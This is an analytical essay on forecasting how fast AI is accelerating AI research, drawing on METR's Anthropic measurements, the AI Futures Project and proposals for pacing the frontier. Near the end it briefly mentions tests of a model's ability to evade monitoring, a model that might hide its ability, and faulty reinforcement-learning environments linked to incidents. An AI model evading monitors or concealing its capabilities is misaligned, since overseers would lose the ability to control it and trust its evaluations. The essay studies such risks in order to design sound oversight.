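Cotra used METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled to infer the uplift to researchers' labour. Capability grows through both training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra widened this to 2 to 3 times because the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain. Better algorithms need experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the uplift to labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra put the uplift needed by now at perhaps 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported.

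The result depends on how much of the doubling is due to AI. METR's central figures imply that AI multiplies the pace by about 1.6. If training compute accounted for half of the old progress, algorithms must improve 1 + 0.6/0.5 = 2.2 times as fast, which requires an uplift of 2.2², or about 5. Under Greenblatt's rule, the same speed-up requires an uplift of only 2.4. An uplift of 10 is therefore at the high end of what the evidence supports, and its match with an informal staff poll adds little support.

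Cotra then let the acceleration compound, as better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra as saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". Cotra does not present this as a firm prediction. That timeline would require the acceleration factor to grow very fast. To fit six years of progress at the old pace into one year, a factor that starts at 2 has to double about every four and a half months.

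In a guest essay for the blog Noahpinion, Naam reaches almost the opposite conclusion, that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's agents succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Running research without people would mean stringing together many such tasks over weeks or months. Naam expects AI to eventually improve itself without human direction, but with diminishing returns. Naam also concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that this forecast may do the same.

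Naam's gap is large even for a sceptic. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop falls short of sustaining itself by a factor of about 1.8, and Ho and Whitfill calculate a factor of about 3. Eth and Davidson think the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. The success rates are also inconclusive, because they measure AI working alone at its present level, and AI could speed up research a lot while people still steer it.

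Cotra's extrapolation and Naam's argument differ on how much each further gain in capability speeds up research. One measure of this is how many years of progress at the old pace it takes to double the factor. The table again uses a distance of six years and a starting factor of 2.

| Old-pace progress needed to double the factor | Time to finish |
|---|---|
| 1.5 years | 1.0 year |
| 3 years | 1.6 |
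| 6 years | 2.2 |
| The factor never grows | 3.0 |

The naive extrapolation assumes that AI's multiplier doubles with every 1.5 years or so of old-pace progress. If Naam is right, returns diminish so quickly that the multiplier can't keep growing, and a doubling takes 3 years of progress or more. Nobody has measured how much progress a doubling takes. Lifland and colleagues run their model with a multiplier of 1.2 in May 2026 and 1.7 in November, which is half a doubling. Anthropic made about a year of old-pace progress in those six months, so the multiplier would double with every two years of progress and the finish would be 1.3 years away. But the May estimate is shaky. If the multiplier was really 1.4 that month, a doubling takes 3.6 years of progress and the finish is 1.8 years away, half a year later.

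### How one estimate moved the AI Futures Project

Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project also started from METR's report. They used its rounded figure of twice the old pace instead of 1.9, which puts AI's multiplier at about 1.7 rather than 1.6. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had given under a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November 2026. The group then estimated in several ways when the superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

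| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a multiplier of 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on automated work | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

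The five methods give dates within about a year and a half of each other, but they aren't independent. They rely heavily on the same METR report and on what Anthropic and its staff say about their own work, so a mistake in those sources would move several of the dates together.

The earliest date deserves the most caution. Keeping only the runs that reach 1.7 selects from the far end of the original forecast, where assumptions about AI tend to be generous. In the median remaining run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That fits poorly with TASTE, where even the best model matched experts' choices less often than other researchers did. When Lifland and colleagues also required a multiplier of 1.2 in May, the predicted dates moved later. METR's range for the pace is 1.3 to 3, so weighting every run by how well it fits that range would be better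 than keeping only those that match one number.

All of the group's forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Lifland's median for the AI researcher had been about 2030. If reaching the finishing point would take six years at the old pace, raising a constant speedup factor from 1.3 to 1.7 brings the date forward by about one year. A three-year shift therefore also requires a closer finishing point or a factor that keeps growing.

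Other people read the same report differently. thezvi puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and thinks many of the people who changed their minds should have done so months earlier. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) moved from expecting superintelligence in "at least the better part of a decade" to expecting it by 2030. *How Low-Dimensional Is Intelligence?* lists explanations under which the pace would soon fall back, including a one-time jump and companies optimising for the metric. It also notes that coders' total pay hasn't noticeably risen, although economists would expect it to if AI had made coders much more productive. That is a fair challenge to claims about the whole economy, but weak evidence about research speed inside one company.

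### When forecasters overrule their own model

The AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust their model's results. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that in December 2025 Lifland made the median for full coding automation a year and a half later, partly to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Experience supported this allowance. At the time of *AI 2027*, the model's median was December 2028 and Lifland's own was 2030, and the later date looked better after critics found bugs in the model.

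Kokotajlo, by contrast, intuitively expected earlier dates than the model gave. He felt that full coding automation couldn't be more than five years away after so much progress in the previous five. He mostly went with the model, but eleven months later the evidence had moved back towards his intuition. One case can't show which of the two is generally more reliable, but it is a reason to publish both figures, as the group does.

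For takeoff speed, Lifland adjusted the model's forecast the other way, towards a faster takeoff. The model gave a 26% chance of going from full coding automation to superintelligence in under a year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, and the possibility that laboratories with vast amounts of AI labour will switch to research that needs fewer experiments. Kokotajlo trusts the model less for takeoff than for timelines, because few people have studied what happens after AI automates research.

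Takeoff is also more sensitive to the path of the factor. Suppose superintelligence requires six more years of progress at the old pace after the finishing point in the worked example, and the factor starts at 2 today.

| Path of the factor | Time to the finishing point | Time from there to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Extra speed halves every year | 4.6 years | 5.9 years |
| Constant | 3.0 | 3.0 |
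| Doubles every year | 1.6 | 0.7 |

The time until the first milestone varies about threefold and the length of the takeoff about eightfold, though all three rows start from the same present acceleration factor. Even a perfect measurement of today's acceleration would therefore leave most of the uncertainty about takeoff. Runs with earlier dates also have faster takeoffs, so a forecaster shouldn't combine an early date from one run with a slow takeoff from another.

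### What experts and superforecasters expected

In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a small pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting many kinds of events. The participants estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029, defined as a two-year period in which effective compute grows by as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

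The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought that faster growth in physical computing power was unlikely, and that improvements after pretraining were most likely to speed up. They then estimated again, assuming that AI had beaten human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Assuming that AI had beaten people at day-long research tasks changed the estimates little, because many participants already expected that by 2027.

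The groups' forecasts therefore differed largely because they disagreed about whether AI would be able to do month-long research. They disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration didn't close that gap.

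METR treats the results as suggestive only. The samples were tiny, the experts weren't representative of AI researchers, some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently, and answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. The survey also came before METR's work inside Anthropic, so its 20% and 8% figures are out of date.

Its definition is still useful for testing a projected path of the acceleration factor. A two-year period that ends before 2029 must start by about January 2027. If the factor is 2 then and stays at 2, the two years bring 4 years of progress at the old pace, short of the 6 required. If the factor doubles every two years, they bring 5.8 years of progress, just short of the requirement, and if it doubles every year, they bring 8.7. These figures assume that the old pace was the same in 2018–2024 as in METR's comparison period for Anthropic,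 which may not be true.

### Learning from a forecast that was too low

Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule converts researcher uplift into research speed, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR's central figures for Anthropic imply a factor of about 1.6. A forecaster whose estimate is this far off has to work out which input was wrong, because each possible error calls for a different revision.

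Greenblatt's own rule converts the forecast to a researcher uplift of 1.3 to 1.6, and METR's figure to about 2.4. AI may therefore have helped researchers more than expected, in which case the estimate of uplift should go up. The rule could also underestimate how much labour speeds up research, but that can't easily explain the whole miss. For it to do so, an uplift of 1.6 would have to make research a full 1.6 times faster, as if a shortage of chips didn't matter.

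The measurement could also be too high. If Anthropic's normal pace was 18 index points a year instead of 15, the same calculation gives an AI multiplier of about 1.4, not far above the forecast. A forecaster who can't tell whether the measurement is too high or the forecast too low should partly adjust both, and should check whether a low estimate of uplift also fed into other forecasts.

The range was also too narrow. Its upper end was only 13% above its lower end, even though the quantity has no agreed measure. After 11 weeks inside the company, METR still wouldn't rule out any value between 1.3 and 3 for the overall pace.

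A low forecast of acceleration doesn't discredit everything else the forecaster believed. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* sets out Greenblatt's doubts about Anthropic's prediction that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. AI could make research at Anthropic 1.6 times as fast and still not reach that level by then.

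Cotra had a similar experience with forecasts for 2026. About a month after publishing them in January, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. Making every date earlier would be too crude a correction, because forecasts have erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project moved its dates years later in 2025 and years earlier in 2026. Forecasters who record each input, with its range and the reason for it, can see which input was wrong.

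## Choosing which measurement to obtain next

A forecaster who records each input can also work out which is most worth measuring. The order of measurement matters because evaluators are few and laboratories won't open all their records. The best order depends on how much each result could change a forecast or a decision, how soon it would arrive, what it would cost to obtain, and how easily someone could distort it.

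### What a measurement is worth

A measurement helps with a decision only if at least one possible result would change the choice:

value = expected cost of deciding without the measurement − expected cost of deciding with it

Suppose a government thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has doubled the speed of research at the leading laboratories. Preparing costs $100 million. Not preparing costs $400 million if speed has doubled and nothing if it hasn't, for an expected cost of $200 million, so the government should prepare. A perfect measurement would have a 50% chance of saving it the $100 million, and is therefore worth $50 million. The accuracies in the table's other rows are invented.

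| Measurement | High reading if speed has doubled | High reading if it hasn't | Chance of a doubling after a low reading | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 0% | $50 million |
| Precise, coding speed only | 85% | 70% | 33% | Nothing |
| Rough, whole laboratory | 80% | 20% | 20% | $10 million |
| Rough, after laboratories learn to hide a doubling | 50% | 20% | 38% | Nothing |

The coding measure doesn't help the government decide because coding has probably become much faster whether or not research has. Even after a low reading, waiting has an expected cost of $133 million, so the government prepares whatever the result. The rough laboratory measure gives a low reading half the time, which cuts the expected cost of waiting to $80 million. The government then saves $20 million by waiting instead of preparing. Gaming the laboratory measure eliminates this gain, although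 the gamed measure still shifts the probability a little.

A late result can be worthless too. If the factor starts at 2 and doubles every year, AI makes as much progress in about 19 months as it would have made in six years at the old pace, so an 18-month trial would end only about a month before that point.

### Coding speed or laboratory speed

The comparison is similar for a forecaster who only wants a more accurate estimate. Suppose a flawless trial finds that coding is exactly eight times as fast. Under Kwa's formulas, researcher uplift could still be anywhere from 1.78 to 4.5, depending on how well extra code replaces other work. Greenblatt's rule converts that range to research that is 1.4 to 2.3 times as fast. A direct measure of laboratory speed gives a narrower range if its error is below about 29% in either direction.

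METR's range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, doesn't meet that standard yet. Nobody has a perfect measure of coding speed either, but having one would not remove the larger uncertainty.

The date also depends on whether the factor grows, so a laboratory should repeat its measurements. A rough measurement every quarter is more useful than a single precise one. If each measurement has a typical random error of 20%, the ratio between two taken a year apart has a typical error of 28%, which is usually small enough to tell a doubling from no change.

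### Measures of research speed

To track how much of the research AI does, Chan and colleagues recommend starting with figures that companies can collect fairly easily: the number of researchers, the distribution of computing power, and the share of research spending that goes to capital, such as chips, rather than people. Capital's share is hard to interpret alone. Suppose a laboratory spends $8 billion on chips and $2 billion on people, then quadruples the first and doubles the second. Capital's share rises from 80% to 89% even if AI does no more of the research than before. Chan and colleagues say their metrics work best in combination.

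Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always one-third of training compute. Measured yearly figures for research compute would replace that assumption and improve estimates of both β and how far labour can replace chips.

Chan and colleagues also propose tracking how researchers use their time, which takes somewhat more effort. It could resolve a question that Anthropic's code count leaves open. If coding was half the job before AI, Kwa's formulas link each possible coding speed-up to a different working week now:

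| Coding speed-up that explains eight times the code | Share of time now spent on code |
|---|---|
| 23-fold | 17% |
| 8-fold | 50% |
| 4.8-fold | 83% |

Even a careless time log could tell these apart, and the AI Futures Model needs the coding speed-up as an input.

Epoch AI's task inventory would help find the work that still holds research back. It divides AI R&D into six categories and more than sixty tasks, and rates each task from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI needs little or no human involvement). Epoch AI split any task whose parts AI would plausibly take over at very different times, and was especially careful with tasks that need taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe. Researchers could report their uplift for each task, and a company could sort its AI usage logs by task.

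Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. The list also describes how people work today. For example, AI systems might not need to write summary memos for each other, and new tasks may appear as old ones disappear.

Anthropic built its automation index on this scale within about three months. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records and sorted them into a tree of 542 entries. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. Business Today reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI judge AI's work. Outside experts could regrade 200 randomly chosen tasks to estimate, within about seven percentage points, how often they disagree with Claude.

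Anthropic plans to publish the index regularly, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, so forecasters could use it to track change. Converting the index into a speedup is harder. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no human time and the rest took as long as before, people would work 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be lower because supervision takes time, or higher because Claude also speeds up work it doesn't lead.

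METR's expenditure horizon measures research productivity in dollars, though only on one well-specified problem at a time. METR (2026) explains that a continuous score can distinguish two models in fewer attempts than a pass-or-fail score can. The Decoder reports that the NanoGPT contributors METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A model that picked better ideas would need less money for the same improvement, so the measure also captures some research taste.

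Controlled comparisons of researchers with and without AI come closest to measuring uplift directly. But Chan and colleagues judge that they take significantly more work than surveys or capability tests, and METR's follow-up trial had problems because developers avoided working without AI.

### Measures of taste and sample efficiency

A laboratory could test research taste on its own queue of experiments. Before each pair of experiments starts, researchers and AI models would separately predict which one will turn out better. The laboratory would then check the predictions against the results, whereas TASTE relies only on experts' opinions. The test would need few extra resources because the laboratory would run most of the experiments anyway. The laboratory should also try a few randomly chosen ideas that people had rejected.

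Distinguishing a judge who is right 60% of the time from one who is right 70% takes about 350 pairs, or 14 months at 25 pairs a month. Older models can judge the same pairs, so a single collection could show how fast AI's judgement has improved, which is the missing evidence for m. Very large experiments are too rare for this method.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) suggests the ratio of computing power used for experiments designed mainly by people to that used for experiments designed mainly by AI as a quicker sign of AI's research taste. Managers who trust AI's judgement will give its experiments more computing power. A company could calculate the ratio from existing records, but it would have some freedom in deciding which experiments count as AI's.

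The natural way to test sample efficiency is to train models with older and newer methods on the same text. If the older methods need 30 billion tokens to match the performance that newer ones reach with 10 billion, sample efficiency has tripled.

Small versions of this measurement are cheap. Training a model with a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 operations, or some 40 hours on one GPU that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At $2.50 an hour, that costs about $100. Making both the model and the text a hundred times larger raises the cost to about $1 million. A laboratory would need to test several sizes, because some methods help more at larger scales. It could publish the ratio without revealing the methods.

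### An order of priority

Evaluators inside a laboratory can collect figures that nobody publishes. METR's assessment of Anthropic took roughly half a person-year. Anthropic now plans to host evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. According to thezvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI will also allow some form of embedded evaluators. These evaluators can check research speed and data efficiency where the company already keeps records, but they can't find a measure of research taste if the company has never made one.

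The times and costs below are rough judgements, with the most urgent measurement first.

| Measurement | Unknown it narrows | First useful result | Extra cost | Easy way to distort it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Research speed, sample efficiency | Months | Low | Withhold records |
| Researchers' use of time | Coding speed-up | Weeks | Low | Misreport hours |
| Fixed-data training tests | Sample efficiency | Weeks | Low to moderate | Choose flattering text |
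| Research compute, staff and spending | β, substitution between labour and chips | Months | Low | Relabel spending |
| Blind ranking of ideas | Research taste | About a year | Moderate | Choose easy pairs |
| Task inventory | Remaining bottlenecks | Months | Moderate | Grade generously |
| Trials with and without AI | Researcher uplift | Six months or more | High | Leave out some tasks |

Anyone forecasting takeoff speed should put blind ranking first, because m matters most for that forecast. A laboratory should start collecting pairs now in any case, because the wait is long.

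### Whether evidence would settle the argument

The suggestion about AI-designed experiments came from a closed workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025 with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. In their January 2026 account, Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not be enough to settle the participants' disagreement. Those with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off early, and each side had assumptions that let it explain away contrary evidence.

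For example, AI models of the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. One side saw this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while the other could blame poor software tools and expect the models to catch up quickly. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous. It may speed up the automation of the remaining tasks, or it may mean that AI is finishing the easy tasks and progress will soon stall.

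Toner and colleagues describe four ways automation could unfold. They differ in more than the share of work that AI takes over.

| View | Share of today's tasks that AI does | Pace of progress | New work for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Approaches all | Keeps accelerating | Little |
| Fizzle | Keeps rising | Levels off | Little |
| Fixed bottleneck | Stops short of all | Limited by the remaining tasks | Little, but old tasks remain |
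| Expanding pie | Keeps rising | Possibly very fast | Keeps appearing |

The share of Anthropic's work led by Claude rose from under 1% to 26%, which fits every view in the table. If one view gave that result a 70% chance and another gave it 65%, seeing it would multiply the odds of the first view against the second by only 1.08. A result with an 80% chance under one view and 20% under the other would multiply the odds by 4. Measuring laboratory speed alongside the share of work that is automated could distinguish an explosion from a fizzle. Updating Epoch AI's inventory every few months, and counting new tasks that only people can do, would test the expanding-pie view.

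The workshop's pessimism is therefore strongest for isolated indicators, and timing gives a firmer reason for it. Toner and colleagues divide AI R&D into levels that rise from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy, and warn that data on the highest levels may not appear until shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from one level to the next. Participants still agreed that collecting indicators would be highly valuable. Benchmarks can give early warning because AI gains an ability before companies use it, while company records arrive later but reflect real work.

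### Anthropic's plan for pacing the frontier

Kaplan's December 2026 post responds to OpenAI's proposal for common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Loss alone would make a poor limit, as OpenAI's models show. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but score 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capabilities index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, and scores 137, according to IT之家. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

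*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports that Kaplan would keep tracking loss and also measure a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI R&D. According to Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026), auditors based inside laboratories would verify the figures, including those for models that outsiders can't use. Laboratories would also wait a set number of days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for AI research.

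Measuring how much AI speeds up R&D would help a forecaster most, but it is the only one of these measurements without an agreed method. The capability score shows how fast AI is improving overall, but not why. Evasion tests are more relevant to safety than to forecasting dates, though a model that can hide its actions might also hide some of its ability. None of the measurements directly tests research taste or sample efficiency.

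A fixed waiting period before staff switch to a new model could provide the comparison case that is missing for research speed. Staff would work with the old model for a known time and then switch, and comparing their research speed in the two periods would give the uplift from one generation of AI to the next. Staff might distort the comparison by postponing work until the better model arrived.

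Loss is useful as a record of progress in pretraining. OpenAI's loss curve falls much faster in 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and less to automation. Outsiders couldn't have identified those causes from the curve.

They also don't know the lowest loss that any model could reach. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the avoidable loss if that minimum is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30.

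### Whether disclosure helps rivals

Publishing these figures could help competitors go faster, which is the reason Anthropic gave for its redactions in METR's report. A competitor learns little about how to train a model from hearing that a laboratory's pace has doubled, but would learn more from a breakdown by training stage, which would show where to look for improvements.

Pachocki accepted that OpenAI's loss curve would give competitors a clearer picture, but published it because he considered the need for shared safety measures more urgent. For more sensitive figures, Chan and colleagues suggest confidential reports to auditors or governments, which could then publish industry totals.

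Totals conceal each company's figure less well when few companies report. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure and learn the other's exactly. Publishing broad ranges after a delay would help. Six-month-old figures on research compute would still be nearly as useful for estimating β, because that estimate depends on years of growth, but would be too old to give today's acceleration factor.

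Rivals might also speed up just because they learn that a competitor has. Keeping methods secret doesn't prevent that, so figures on the size of the acceleration may be better suited to confidential reporting than figures on staff or spending.

### Gaming a measure tied to a rule

Under Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to target it. Kaplan argues that laboratories could make a model's loss look worse while barely reducing its ability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a model could surely be extremely capable without using the letter Z. If 0.4% of tokens contained a Z and the model's loss on each rose by 20, its average loss would rise by 0.08. Measured by loss, that would cancel the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

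A limit on loss could also lead companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from what people intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Measures of self-acceleration face the same pressure. Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold for a twofold speed-up. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* describes recommendations to the state's legislature that would allow a cap on the computing power a company devotes to AI doing AI research. A company close to such a cap would have good reason to credit a person with experiments that AI designed.

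Larsen and colleagues still think a loss limit would be harder to game than a written argument that a model is safe, because it uses a concrete number, and they would include it as one of several components. Using several measures helps if a trick that lowers one leaves the others unchanged. For example, a model without the letter Z would still score well on a capabilities index.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job and publish audited totals. They argue that the basic version wouldn't withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's computing power normally and 20% during a slowdown, so the difference would be obvious even with an error of six percentage points. An audited log would also give forecasters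 the research-compute figures they lack.

### When researchers won't work without AI

Higher pay would bring some volunteers back to trials without AI, but a laboratory is unlikely to let its best researchers work slowly for months.

A laboratory can measure how much a new model raises its researchers' output without asking anyone to give up AI. When the model is ready, the laboratory can give it to a randomly chosen half of its researchers a month early, while the others keep the previous model. If the standard deviation of researchers' monthly output is about half the average, and the new model raises output by 20%, about 100 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

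Four such comparisons in a row, each showing a 20% gain, would compound to an uplift of about 2.1, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.7. The laboratory would still need an agreed way to score a month's research, perhaps by having senior staff rate results without knowing which model the researcher used. The two groups also share code and ideas, which would make the gain look smaller. The series can start only from today's models, so it would measure growth in AI's help from now on, but not the help AI already gives.
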